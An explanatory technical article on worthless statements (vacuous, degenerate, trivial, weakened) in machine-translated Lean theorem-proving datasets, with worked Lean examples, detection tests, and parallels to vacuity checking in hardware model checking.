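# Vacuous, trivial and degenerate statements in synthetic formal datasets

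## How synthetic formal statements are made, and four ways a provable one can be worthless

A synthetic formal dataset is a collection of mathematical theorems that a language model has written in the language of a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program for stating theorems precisely and checking their proofs mechanically; most of the work described here uses Lean. Developers train automated theorem provers on these collections, and sometimes test them on the collections too, because people have formalized far too little mathematics by hand to train a large model. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained Google DeepMind's AlphaProof on about 80 million formal statements, which a translation model had produced from about 1 million problems in ordinary language. Goedel-Pset-v1, an open collection, holds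 1.64 million statements, according to *Beyond the Library* (2026).

A dataset of 80 million statements is too large for people to read. Lean can confirm that each accepted proof is correct, but some provable statements are worthless, meaning that their proofs show nothing the dataset's makers wanted to teach or test. Knowing what a formal statement contains and exactly what Lean checks helps explain how such statements arise.

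### What a Lean statement looks like

MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-style problems, includes a question about an exam. A morning class averages 84 and an afternoon class 70, the class sizes stand in the ratio 3 to 4, and the task is to show that all the students together average 76. In Lean, with slightly simplified notation, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem exam_mean (m a : ℕ) (hm : 0 < m) (ha : 0 < a)
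    (hr : (m : ℝ) / a = 3 / 4) :
    (84 * (m : ℝ) + 70 * a) / (m + a) = 76 := by
  sorry
```

The variables `m` and `a` stand for the class sizes, and `ℕ` is the type of natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Three named hypotheses follow, which are that both classes have students and that the ratio is 3 to 4. The colon after the last hypothesis, outside all the brackets, introduces the conclusion, or goal, which runs up to `:=`. The annotation `(m : ℝ)` makes Lean treat `m` as a real number, so that the division is ordinary division. The proof belongs after `by`, where the keyword `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts for any goal, with a warning. Translation models usually produce statements in this unfinished form, as in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026), so that Lean can check a statement's grammar and types before anyone has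 a proof.

The real numbers and their division come from Mathlib, a community-maintained library of definitions and proved theorems. Mathlib's definitions therefore determine what a statement means, and that is not always what a mathematician would expect from the symbols.

People and models build proofs out of tactics, which are small programs that act on the current hypotheses and goals, for example by splitting a goal in two or rewriting it with a known equation. A call to a tactic that searches by itself is an automation call. Among such tactics, `simp` simplifies with a large stock of library lemmas, `omega` proves linear arithmetic statements over the integers and natural numbers, and `aesop` tries many rules in a tree search. The language model DeepSeek-Prover solved the exam problem with eight tactic calls, including two to `field_simp`, which clears denominators, and a final one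 to `linarith`, which proves linear arithmetic statements.

Each tactic produces part of a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks that term. The Lean Language Reference describes the kernel as doing only this, so a bug in a tactic may make a proof fail but should not let a wrong one pass.

### What the kernel certifies

The kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in force. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) places that check in a chain of five steps. Someone poses an informal problem, a person or program translates it into Lean, a prover proposes a proof, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and an evaluation script turns the verdicts into a score. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth step. According to *Validating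 a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can show that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

Deleting `: ℝ` from the hypothesis `hr` in the exam problem makes the theorem false, but Lean still accepts the file. Without `: ℝ`, Lean interprets the line in natural numbers, where division rounds down and 3/4 equals 0, so the hypothesis means only that the morning class is the smaller one.

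Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal mathematics into formal statements, and a formal statement is faithful when it means the same thing as its source. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) count an output as correct (R) only if the prover accepts it (V) and it preserves the meaning of the source (M), which they write as R = V ∧ M. When they tested Reflexion, a method in which a model keeps revising its own draft, on miniF2F, Lean accepted 95.9% of the outputs, while 75.0% were both accepted and judged faithful by a language model. The judge makes mistakes, so the size of this gap is approximate, but the share of correct outputs can never exceed the share Lean accepts.

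Compilation without a proof is even weaker evidence. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, warns that a file can type-check even when its theorem has no mathematical content, so it keeps a list of suspicious patterns.

### From informal problem to training data

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) documents each stage of an early, large example of the usual pipeline. The process began with scraping the web for high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competition problems, which yielded 869,659 natural-language problems after cleaning. The collection favoured algebra and number theory, because problems with explicit conditions and a definite goal are easier to translate than those that first need elaborate definitions.

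The translator was a 7-billion-parameter language model. It was initially poor at the task, so the team trained it on Lean statements from Mathlib paired with GPT-4's English descriptions of them. The model then translated the scraped problems, with the answers included in the prompt.

The team then applied two filters. First, the model graded each statement from "excellent" to "poor", and the team discarded everything below "above average". The five grading criteria were relevance to current research, depth, interdisciplinary potential, community needs and innovativeness. The prompt also had the model restate the Lean code in English, but none of the criteria was whether the statement matched the original problem. The second filter, hypothesis rejection, discarded a statement when the model could prove False from its hypotheses. After both filters, 712,073 statements remained.

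The model then wrote complete proofs for each statement, Lean checked them, and the verified pairs of theorem and proof became training data. The retrained model repeated the translation and proving until further rounds brought little improvement. The final collection held about 8 million statements with proofs.

Training a prover repeatedly on the proofs it has itself found and had checked is called expert iteration. The team tracked its effect with a pass rate, the share of a fixed set of statements that the model proves. A prover can try each statement many times, so the usual form is pass@k, which counts a statement as proved if any of k attempts succeeds. On the miniF2F test problems, pass@128 climbed from 34.0% for the initial model to 46.3% after four further rounds. The choice of k matters a good deal when comparing such figures: the finished model scored 30.0% with a single attempt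 and 50.0% with 65,536. (In work on translation, "pass rate" often means something else, namely the share of translations that compile.)

Expert iteration trains on whatever proofs Lean accepts. If a statement with contradictory hypotheses passes the second filter, it yields a valid proof, which is added to the next round's training data and treated the same as a good one.

Later systems keep the same basic loop. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover that revises failed attempts in response to Lean's error messages, and a corpus of 1.77 million statements and 6.86 million verified proofs. Part of that corpus comes from earlier machine-translated collections, including Goedel-Pset. The builders merged these collections, removed duplicate theorem signatures, ran existing provers on the remainder and kept the proofs that Lean verified. None of these steps would remove a worthless statement, and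 the last favours such statements because they are often easy to prove. Defects can therefore pass from one corpus to the next.

Developers treat such data with some caution. *Discover and Prove* (2026) notes that machine-translated statements are not guaranteed to have the correct meaning, and that developers of provers use them more for reinforcement learning than for evaluation. This limits the effect of faulty statements on published scores, but provers still train on them.

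### Four kinds of worthless statement

Any theorem of the sort shown above has the form "for all x, if H(x) then C(x)", where x stands for the variables, H for the combined hypotheses and C for the conclusion. The table defines each kind in those terms.

| Kind | Definition | What one needs in order to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | H implies False, so any conclusion follows | The formal statement |
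| Degenerate | An operation returns a default value, and the content of H or C collapses as a result | The formal statement, and the source to settle what the author intended |
| Trivial | A named automation procedure closes the goal within a named budget | A chosen procedure and budget |
| Weakened | The intended theorem yields the statement, but the statement does not yield the intended theorem | The informal source |

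Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate vacuity with a minimal theorem that assumes an integer x satisfies both x < 0 and x > 0, and concludes that x has some property P. The proof derives a contradiction from the hypotheses and doesn't use P, so the same proof works for the negation of P. Variables can also make a theorem vacuous, for instance when x ranges over a type with no elements.

The definition needs one exception, because some good theorems have False as their conclusion. For example, the irrationality of √2 can be stated as "if p² = 2q² and q ≠ 0, for natural numbers p and q, then False", and the whole content of this theorem is that its hypotheses contradict each other. The word "vacuous" should apply only to statements with contradictory hypotheses and a conclusion other than False.

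Degenerate statements exist because every function in Lean must return a value for every input. Mathematicians leave 1/0 undefined, but Mathlib sets it to 0. The claim that x/0 = 0 for every real x is therefore provable, but only because of this library convention. A checker can spot the risk from the formal text alone by looking for a division without a guard, which is a hypothesis such as b ≠ 0 that keeps the operation inside its ordinary domain. Whether the default value does harm depends on the source. For example, subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the result would otherwise be negative, which is wrong for a temperature difference but right for the number of items left in a shop.

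Triviality is different because a trivial statement need not contain any mistake. "2 + 2 = 4" is faithful to its source, but a prover learns and demonstrates nothing by proving it. Whether a statement counts as trivial also depends on the tool used to test it. *MathlibLemma* (2026), a benchmark of machine-proposed lemmas, set aside 289 statements that `aesop` closed and kept 4,028 for the main benchmark. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tries a fixed list of tactics, and the results do not match human difficulty very well. `aesop` proved that a sum of four even numbers is even, but no tactic on the list proved that n is even exactly when 2 divides n, although Mathlib already has that fact as a lemma. A statement that passes such a test was not proved by particular tools at particular settings, and it may still be an easy exercise.

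In the definition of a weakened statement, "yields" has to mean more than plain implication, because in classical logic any two true statements imply each other. If the intended theorem and the formal statement are both provable, a strong enough prover can derive either from the other by ignoring the premise and proving the conclusion from scratch. The comparison therefore has to limit effort. A statement is weakened if a short argument derives it from the intended theorem and no similarly short argument leads back. Hubert and colleagues faced the same problem when they selected training examples for AlphaProof's translator. To decide whether a machine translation matched an expert's version, they had a low-compute version of AlphaProof try to prove the two equivalent. Whatever their reason for limiting compute, the test would be much less informative without a limit, because a strong enough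 prover could show that any two provable statements are equivalent.

Often the loss is easy to see. In Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then determine when equality holds, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that widely used versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. Other cases are harder to spot. In their appendix, Xin and colleagues present a translated exercise on binomial coefficients as "semantically faithful and effective". The conclusion is that some k exists such that, if a certain equation holds for k, then some m exists such that, if a second equation holds for m, then m = k. This can be proved by picking any k and setting m equal to it, without computing any binomial coefficients. Xin and colleagues chose this exercise as an example of good translation, which suggests that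 human readers can easily miss such flaws.

### One statement of several kinds

The kinds are not exclusive, and one of them frequently causes another. FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, includes an exercise about a sequence a₁, a₂, … in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d with d dividing n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. With the names changed, and with a proof added, the formal version reads:

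```lean
example (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (hf : ∀ m : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ m.divisors, f d = 2 ^ m) :
    ∀ m : ℕ, m ∣ f m := by
  have h := hf 0    -- an empty sum equals 2 ^ 0, that is, 0 = 1
  simp at h
```

The source is about positive integers, but the Lean hypothesis also covers m = 0. Every natural number divides 0, so its set of divisors is infinite, and Mathlib defines `Nat.divisors 0` as the empty set by convention. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, calls that a junk value in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024). An empty sum is 0 but 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis includes the claim 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved.

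So a default value has made the statement vacuous, and nearly trivial too. Once the proof has singled out m = 0, one call to `simp` finishes it, and a procedure that routinely tries small numbers could prove it unaided. Whether a bare automation call would find 0 depends on the call, so whether the statement counts as trivial again depends on the automation used.

The repair needs the guard 0 < m in both the hypothesis and the conclusion. If it goes into the hypothesis alone, the contradiction disappears but the theorem becomes false, because nothing now constrains f at 0, so f 0 could be 7, and 0 does not divide 7. With both guards in place, the theorem is a respectable exercise. The term f n counts the binary strings of length n that do not consist of a shorter string repeated, and these fall into groups of n under rotation, so n divides their number.

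### False statements, unfaithful statements and invalid proofs

False statements are a separate problem from worthless ones, because they cannot be proved. CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, once contained an example. The original problem states that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is marked in red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct, so all 997 could be in the same place, giving only one red point. A prover can search forever for a proof of such a statement, so false statements waste computation and lower pass rates, whereas worthless ones tend to raise them.

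False statements are common in raw translations. Xin and colleagues put the share at 20% or more even after filtering. To save effort, they searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, stopping when they found either. As they describe it, the negation keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. They add that a proof of one shows the other to be unprovable, which is true only if the hypotheses are consistent. Contradictory hypotheses imply both the conclusion and its negation, so the search may stop at once with a valid proof of either, and the result doesn't show that the hypotheses were contradictory. AlphaProof negates the entire statement, so a disproof must exhibit a case in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. A vacuous statement has no such case, so AlphaProof can prove it but never disprove it, and it again looks like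 an ordinary theorem.

Unfaithful statements form a much larger class, and many of them are worth having. In a 1981 Olympiad problem, three rules define a function f, and contestants must determine f(4, 1981). The miniF2F version requires a proof of a formula for f(4, y + 1) in terms of f(4, y). This is a different task, but it still takes a real argument from the rules. Sometimes an unfaithful statement is stronger than its source. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a linear algebra exercise in the benchmark ProofNet for omitting the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. But the more general claim is true, since every subspace of a vector space has a complement given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include.

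Hubert and colleagues go further, and argue that every translated statement is useful for training "regardless of its fidelity", because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. This matters because the translator often made mistakes. When Lean experts assessed it on 50 representative Olympiad problems, it got 60% right at the first attempt, and only a third of those in combinatorics. The argument is convincing for statements that are wrong but substantial. The DeepSeek-Prover experiments also give it some support, since training on only the statements graded "fair" or "poor" still raised pass@128 on the miniF2F test from 27.5% to 38.1%, compared with 42.6% for an equal amount of better-graded data. This evidence is indirect, because a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a statement was translated unfaithfully.

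The argument is weaker for vacuous statements, because they train a prover to find flaws in translations. AlphaProof's training scheme offers partial protection, since it lowers the priority of any problem that the system proves several times in a row. Statements that a single automation call can prove therefore soon drop out of training. Statements whose contradictions are harder to find remain, because the scheme gives high priority to problems that the system sometimes proves and sometimes fails to prove.

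An invalid proof is a different problem, because the statement itself may be flawless. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean meant that the tactic `apply?` could leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. Combined with a second error, this led Lean to report success for theorems its kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Added axioms have a similar effect. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so if a file declares the desired result as an axiom, a prover can just cite it.

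Better checking catches faults of this kind. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof relies on, and ordinary mathematics should need no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. For proofs from untrusted sources, among which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. It confirms that the submitted theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement, allows only approved axioms, and can run the proof through several independently written kernels. Comparator does not check that the trusted copy means what its author intended. The two-line proof of the divisor exercise would pass all these checks, because the proof itself is correct.

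## Contradictory hypotheses

The two-line proof of the divisor exercise relies on the principle of explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every proposition. The Lean Language Reference defines `False` as a proposition with no introduction rule, so nobody can prove it without assumptions. Contradictory assumptions yield a proof of `False`, which the function `False.elim` converts into a proof of any proposition.

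The tactic `exfalso` uses this function to replace the current goal with `False`:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hnP : ¬P) : Q := by
  exfalso        -- the goal is now False instead of Q
  exact hnP hP
```

Rémy Degenne points out in the Zulip Chat Archive that Lean defines `¬P` as `P → False`. This means `hnP` turns a proof of P into a proof of False. The example assumes nothing about Q, so Q could be true, like Pythagoras' theorem, or false, like the claim that 7 is even.

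In its teaching notes, Imperial College London tells students to use `exfalso` only when they can deduce a contradiction from their hypotheses, typically during a proof by contradiction. In such a proof, the mathematician deliberately introduces the contradiction by assuming the opposite of the goal, whereas the hypotheses of a vacuous statement are already contradictory before the proof starts, usually because of a mistake in translation.

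### How translation creates contradictions

Xin and colleagues print this statement, which their model generated:

```lean
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) :
    θ = 5 * Real.pi / 3
```

The quantifier `∀` in `h₀` applies the equations to every complex number, although they look like conditions on one particular number. Putting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, so the line `simpa using h₀ 1` proves False. The conclusion is also wrong, because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3 and no θ that satisfies `h₁` can equal 5π/3, but Lean still accepts a proof. Deleting the quantifier would not fix the statement, because any z with z² = −1 has z⁶ = (−1)³ = −1, not 1.

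A subtler contradiction appears in an early CombiBench formalization of Problem C6 from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. In the problem, W is an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b, and its minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W, and contestants must prove that there are at least n ubiquitous nonempty words. The formalization expressed the minimality of N as the condition that no smaller number is a period.

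Mathematicians take it for granted that a period is positive, but Mathlib does not require this. Its definition, which the search engine LeanSearch displays, calls f periodic with period c if f(x + c) = f(x) for all x, and c can be 0. Every function therefore has period 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show how this makes the hypotheses contradictory. With the unneeded hypotheses left out, the derivation takes three steps:

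```lean
example (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n N : ℕ) (hN : 2 ^ n < N)
    (hmin : ∀ N' : ℕ, N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N') :
    False := by
  have hpos : 0 < N := lt_of_le_of_lt (Nat.zero_le _) hN
  have hzero : Function.Periodic W ((0 : ℕ) : ℤ) := by
    intro x
    simp
  exact hmin 0 hpos hzero
```

The first step, `hpos`, shows that N is positive, because it exceeds 2ⁿ, which is at least 0. The second, `hzero`, shows that 0 is a period of W, because x + 0 = x. In the last line, `hmin 0 hpos` proves that 0 is not a period, and applying it to `hzero` gives False. The argument doesn't use the letters, the ubiquitous words or even the fact that N is a period of W.

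The repair is to restrict the hypothesis to positive numbers:

```lean
(hmin : ∀ N' : ℕ, 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The hypotheses can now all hold at once, for example when n = 1, N = 3 and the word is aab repeated forever. Then 3 is greater than 2¹, shifting the word by 3 places leaves it unchanged, and shifting it by 1 or 2 places does not.

A translator can also misread notation. Another of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples begins with positive real numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁ so that a sum can wrap around from the last term to the first. Here aₙ₊₁ is only a second name for a₁. The Lean version has a sequence of n + 1 terms and requires the whole sequence to be strictly increasing and its last term to equal its first, which is impossible for n ≥ 1.

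As printed, however, the statement allows n = 0. The sequence then has a single term, which is both first and last, and it counts as strictly increasing because there are no other terms to compare. The hypotheses are therefore consistent, and False cannot be derived from them, even though they exclude every case the problem was about. Adding the hypothesis 0 < n before testing would expose the contradiction.

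The hardest example to spot comes from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work published by the US standards institute NIST. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a project to formalize it with language-model agents. Entry 7.13.5 concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z. This function has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant of the complex plane, and the entry describes where they lie when listed in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version, with the function's name shortened to C, had these hypotheses about a sequence z₀, z₁, …:

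```lean
(hzero : ∀ n, C (z n) = 0)
(hquad : ∀ n, 0 < (z n).re ∧ 0 < (z n).im)
(hmono : StrictMono (fun n ↦ (z n).re))
(hall  : ∀ w : ℂ, C w = 0 → 0 < w.re → 0 < w.im → ∃ n, z n = w)
```

Together the hypotheses require the sequence to list every zero in the first quadrant in order of increasing real part, which is impossible. If x + iy is a zero, then so is y + ix. There are also zeros arbitrarily close to the real axis, so some zero x + iy in the first quadrant has y smaller than the real part of z₀. Then y + ix is also a zero in the first quadrant, and its real part is y. By `hall` it must appear in the sequence, but by `hmono` no term has a smaller real part than z₀.

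Changing "real part" to "absolute value" would not fix this. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a list that contains both cannot be strictly increasing. The DLMF formula describes only the zeros near the real axis, and a sound version would probably have to list only those with y < x.

Mei and Douglas had two language-model checks. In one, a model compared the Lean statement with the source directly. In the other, a model translated the Lean into English without seeing the comments, and a second model compared the English with the source. The statement passed both checks, and the other methods they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 as single judges, also accepted it. The judges missed both the visible difference between "real part" and "absolute value" and its mathematical consequence. The project found the contradiction only when reviewing the finished proof.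 Mei and Douglas then built a mechanical check in response to this case, so the fact that it flags the statement illustrates how the check works but does not test it independently.

### Four tests

The table sets out four ways of testing a statement with hypotheses H and conclusion C.

| Test | Procedure | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis rejection | Replace C with False and let a prover make a fixed number of attempts | H is contradictory | H may be consistent or not |
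| Quick refutation | Run `omega` and `simp` on the negation of H | H is contradictory | H may be consistent or not |
| Opaque-goal test | Take a finished proof, replace C with an unknown proposition and compile the proof again | H is contradictory | The proof depends on C, but H may still be contradictory |
| Witness search | Look for values that satisfy H and have Lean check them | H is consistent | H may be consistent or not |

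Hypothesis rejection catches only the contradictions that its prover can prove. Xin and colleagues used DeepSeek-Prover itself as the prover, so the filter improved whenever they retrained the model and repeated the process. Retraining doesn't help when the model misses a contradiction during filtering but then finds it while searching for a proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' vacuity checker performs the quick refutation. It takes little computation and settles cases such as x < 0 and x > 0, where the contradiction follows from linear arithmetic. A separate checker looks for variables that range over an empty type. However, neither `omega` nor `simp` is built to choose a promising value for a quantified variable, which several of the examples above require. A simple extra step would be to substitute 0 into every hypothesis that begins "for all". This would expose the complex-number example,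 where 0² = −1 is false, as well as the period-0 error in C6 and the divisor exercise.

For the opaque-goal test, Mei and Douglas replace the conclusion with a placeholder called `VacQ`, about which the proof can know nothing. Here is the test applied to the divisor exercise, whose original conclusion was that m divides f(m) for every m:

```lean
example (VacQ : Prop) (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (hf : ∀ m : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ m.divisors, f d = 2 ^ m) :
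    VacQ := by
  have h := hf 0
  simp at h
```

If a proof still compiles after an arbitrary proposition `VacQ` replaces the theorem's conclusion, the hypotheses must be contradictory, because the same proof would work for False. An ordinary proof by contradiction does not trigger this test, because it relies on assuming the negation of the conclusion, which is useless once the conclusion is `VacQ`.

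The opaque-goal test needs only one more compilation and no further proof search, since the prover has already found the contradiction. This is a considerable advantage for a statement like DLMF 7.13.5. To derive False from its hypotheses, a prover needs the fact that the zeros approach the real axis, which is part of what the theorem was meant to establish. Hypothesis rejection would therefore need a prover with much of the ability required to prove the theorem itself. However, the opaque-goal test requires an existing proof, so it can clean a set of proved theorems but not a benchmark of unsolved ones.

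The test can also miss a contradiction. If the proof of the divisor exercise had begun with `intro m`, a routine first step for a goal of the form "for all m", it would have failed to compile against `VacQ`, which doesn't have that form. The statement would have passed the test even though the rest of the proof ignored the goal. The test also misses the contradiction when a proof derives the conclusion from a consistent subset of the hypotheses.

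Only the witness search can show that hypotheses are consistent. For the exam problem about two classes, the values m = 3 and a = 4 are enough:

```lean
example : ∃ m a : ℕ, 0 < m ∧ 0 < a ∧ (m : ℝ) / a = 3 / 4 :=
  ⟨3, 4, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

Users of Isabelle, another proof assistant, gave similar advice. Alex Weisberger asked them for help after proving several propositions that turned out to be true only because nothing could satisfy their assumptions. One suggestion was to try to prove False from the assumptions with Sledgehammer, a tool that passes goals to external automated provers. Another was to make False the conclusion and run Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples. For the lemma "if x < 1, then False", the counterexample x = 0 shows that the assumption can be satisfied. Weisberger had already seen a stricter recommendation, in a style guide by Gerwin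 Klein, to prove that a theorem's assumptions are satisfiable.

In another reply in the same discussion, a participant said he had once generated conjectures by algorithm and found that most were vacuous. He extracted the premises of each one and ran Nitpick and a second tool, Quickcheck, on them, which took some programming inside Isabelle.

Lean users have less help of this kind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that Nitpick translates a problem into a simpler logic and searches for finite models, and that Lean's richer type system makes this approach difficult. Their own checker searches small finite ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for values that satisfy the hypotheses but violate the conclusion. Any counterexample it finds shows that the statement is false but not vacuous, since its hypotheses can be satisfied.

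Someone should still look at the witnesses. For the wrap-around sequence, a search would quickly find one with n = 0 and a single number. This proves the hypotheses consistent, but a reader who sees that every witness has n = 0 will know that something is wrong. Witnesses are also hard to find when a variable is a function or an infinite sequence, as in C6, because no short list of candidates covers the possibilities.

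### Why a failed search proves nothing

When a prover fails to derive False, the hypotheses may be consistent, or the prover may have been too weak or stopped too early. Better engineering can make the second case less likely but cannot rule it out, because no algorithm can correctly classify every set of hypotheses as consistent or contradictory. A hypothesis can state that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every equation of this kind.

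Running hypothesis rejection together with a witness search classifies each statement as contradictory, consistent or unresolved. A pipeline that uses hypothesis rejection alone treats every unresolved statement as consistent. The risk is limited because a prover that fails to find a contradiction when looking for one is unlikely to find it in a similar number of attempts at the original goal. The statement will therefore seldom contribute a vacuous proof. The risk grows when developers pass the same statements to a stronger prover or allow many more attempts.

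### Fermat's Last Theorem and the problem of splitting

Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. One can state it in Lean in two ways:

```lean
theorem fermat₁ (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z)
    (hn : 2 < n) (h : x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n) : False := by
  sorry

theorem fermat₂ (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z)
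    (hn : 2 < n) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The first version has contradictory hypotheses, and proving the contradiction took mathematicians more than 350 years. The hypotheses of the second are consistent, since x = y = z = 1 and n = 3 satisfy them. Yet the two versions express the same proposition, because `a ≠ b` is Lean's shorthand for `a = b → False`. They differ only in whether the equation comes before or after the colon.

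In classical logic, "H implies C" is equivalent to "H and not C together imply False", so any theorem can be rewritten to have contradictory hypotheses by adding the negation of its conclusion to them and making False the new conclusion. Whether a statement has contradictory hypotheses therefore depends on how its writer split it into hypotheses and conclusion.

The same error in a source problem can make its formal translation easy to prove or impossible to prove, depending on where the translator puts the conditions. In one of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples, the source problem asks for quadratics f(x) = ax² + bx + c with positive integer coefficients and f(p) = f(q) = 17 for two different primes p and q, among other conditions. No such quadratic exists, because f(p) = f(q) forces b = −a(p + q), which is negative. If a translator made these conditions hypotheses, the result would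 be vacuous and easy to prove. The actual translation puts them inside the definition of a set and asserts that the product of the set's elements leaves a remainder of 71 on division by 100. If all the conditions carry over, the set is empty and its product is 1 by convention, so the statement is false.

Like the definition of "vacuous", a filter needs an exception for theorems such as `fermat₁`. Hypothesis rejection replaces the conclusion with False, but here the conclusion is already False, so the test is an attempt to prove the original theorem. Without an exception, the filter would discard every such theorem that the prover could prove and keep the ones it couldn't. Xin and colleagues mention no exception in their account of the filter. Writing the conclusion with `≠` protects a theorem only if the filter leaves the conclusion unchanged. A tool that first moves every assumption in front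 of the colon will turn `fermat₂` into `fermat₁`.

Exempting every statement that ends in False would let some worthless theorems through. If a translator added x < 0 to the hypotheses of `fermat₁`, the theorem would still end in False, but it would be worthless because no natural number is negative. A better rule is to move one hypothesis at a time into the conclusion, negated, and check whether the remaining hypotheses are consistent. For the correct `fermat₁`, moving the equation leaves hypotheses that x = y = z = 1 and n = 3 satisfy, so the theorem passes. With x < 0 added, the remaining hypotheses are contradictory whichever one the filter moves, so it can reject the statement.

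Even this exception does not cover some good theorems. A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Leonhard Euler proved that every odd perfect number is a prime power times a square, although he had no example of such a number. If none exists, the hypotheses of Euler's theorem are contradictory and its conclusion is not False, so the theorem is vacuous by definition. A filter that required a witness would have rejected it. But Euler's argument derives the form of the number from the assumption that it is odd and perfect, and would not compile with `VacQ` as its conclusion. In a case like this, how the proof works is a better guide to the theorem's value than whether its hypotheses can hold.

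### Vacuity in hardware verification

Hardware engineers met the same difficulty in the 1990s. They use model checking, in which a program examines every state that a chip design can reach and reports whether a required property holds, such as that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. If the model of the chip's surroundings never sends a request, this property holds whatever the chip does. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), Beatty and Bryant introduced the term "antecedent failure" for this in 1994. The antecedent is the "if" part of the property.

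Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. Engineers wrote those specifications for particular chips, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for machine-translated mathematics, but it shows that the problem predates language models.

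Beer and colleagues also gave a broader definition, which covers more than the "if" part. A component of a property does not affect it, for a given design, if replacing that component with any other formula never changes whether the property holds. The property passes vacuously if it holds and has such a component. A checker cannot try every replacement, but Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, who extended the definition to a more expressive logic, showed that one replacement per occurrence is enough. The checker replaces an occurrence with False if making it true can only help the property hold, and with True if making it true can only hurt.

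The tests for Lean statements are special cases of vacuity detection in model checking. Making C true can only help "H implies C" hold, so Kupferman and Vardi's method replaces C with False, which is the hypothesis rejection test. The opaque-goal test is closer to the original definition of vacuity because its unknown proposition stands for any formula. A model checker can decide whether the modified property holds for a finite design, and if it doesn't, the conclusion matters. But when a Lean prover fails on the modified statement, the statement may still be provable, and a failed opaque-goal test applies to only one proof.

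Beer and colleagues' full definition of vacuity would be too broad for mathematics, since it also covers unnecessary hypotheses. Mei and Douglas give an example from the DLMF, the identity Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs) for every complex s that is not an integer. In Lean the identity also holds at the integers, because default values make both sides 0 there. The theorem would still hold with its hypothesis replaced by True, so it is vacuous by this definition, even though it is a faithful version of a substantial result.

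Definitions of vacuity from model checking also refer to a particular design, and a Lean theorem has no equivalent. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the closer problem of defining vacuity for a specification when there is no system to check it against.

Experience in hardware verification later cast doubt on the broad definition too. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every detected vacuity a problem, although some definitions require very computationally demanding checks. The paper returns to antecedent failure, in a form suited to properties that unfold over time.

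*An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) proposes the method most similar to the opaque-goal test. It treats vacuity as a defect in the justification that a model checker gives for its verdict, and argues that existing definitions were too broad for that purpose. Its method examines only the proof that the model checker generates automatically, which avoids running the checker several times. By this standard, Euler's theorem would not count as vacuous even if odd perfect numbers did not exist.

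Software verification has versions of both approaches. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes a tool that appends `assert false` to each rule about a program. If the tool can still verify the rule, no input reaches the assertion, so the rule's requirements exclude every input. This is a form of hypothesis rejection. Certora warns that contradictions in practice often come from a combination of requirements rather than a single one, as in the DLMF example.

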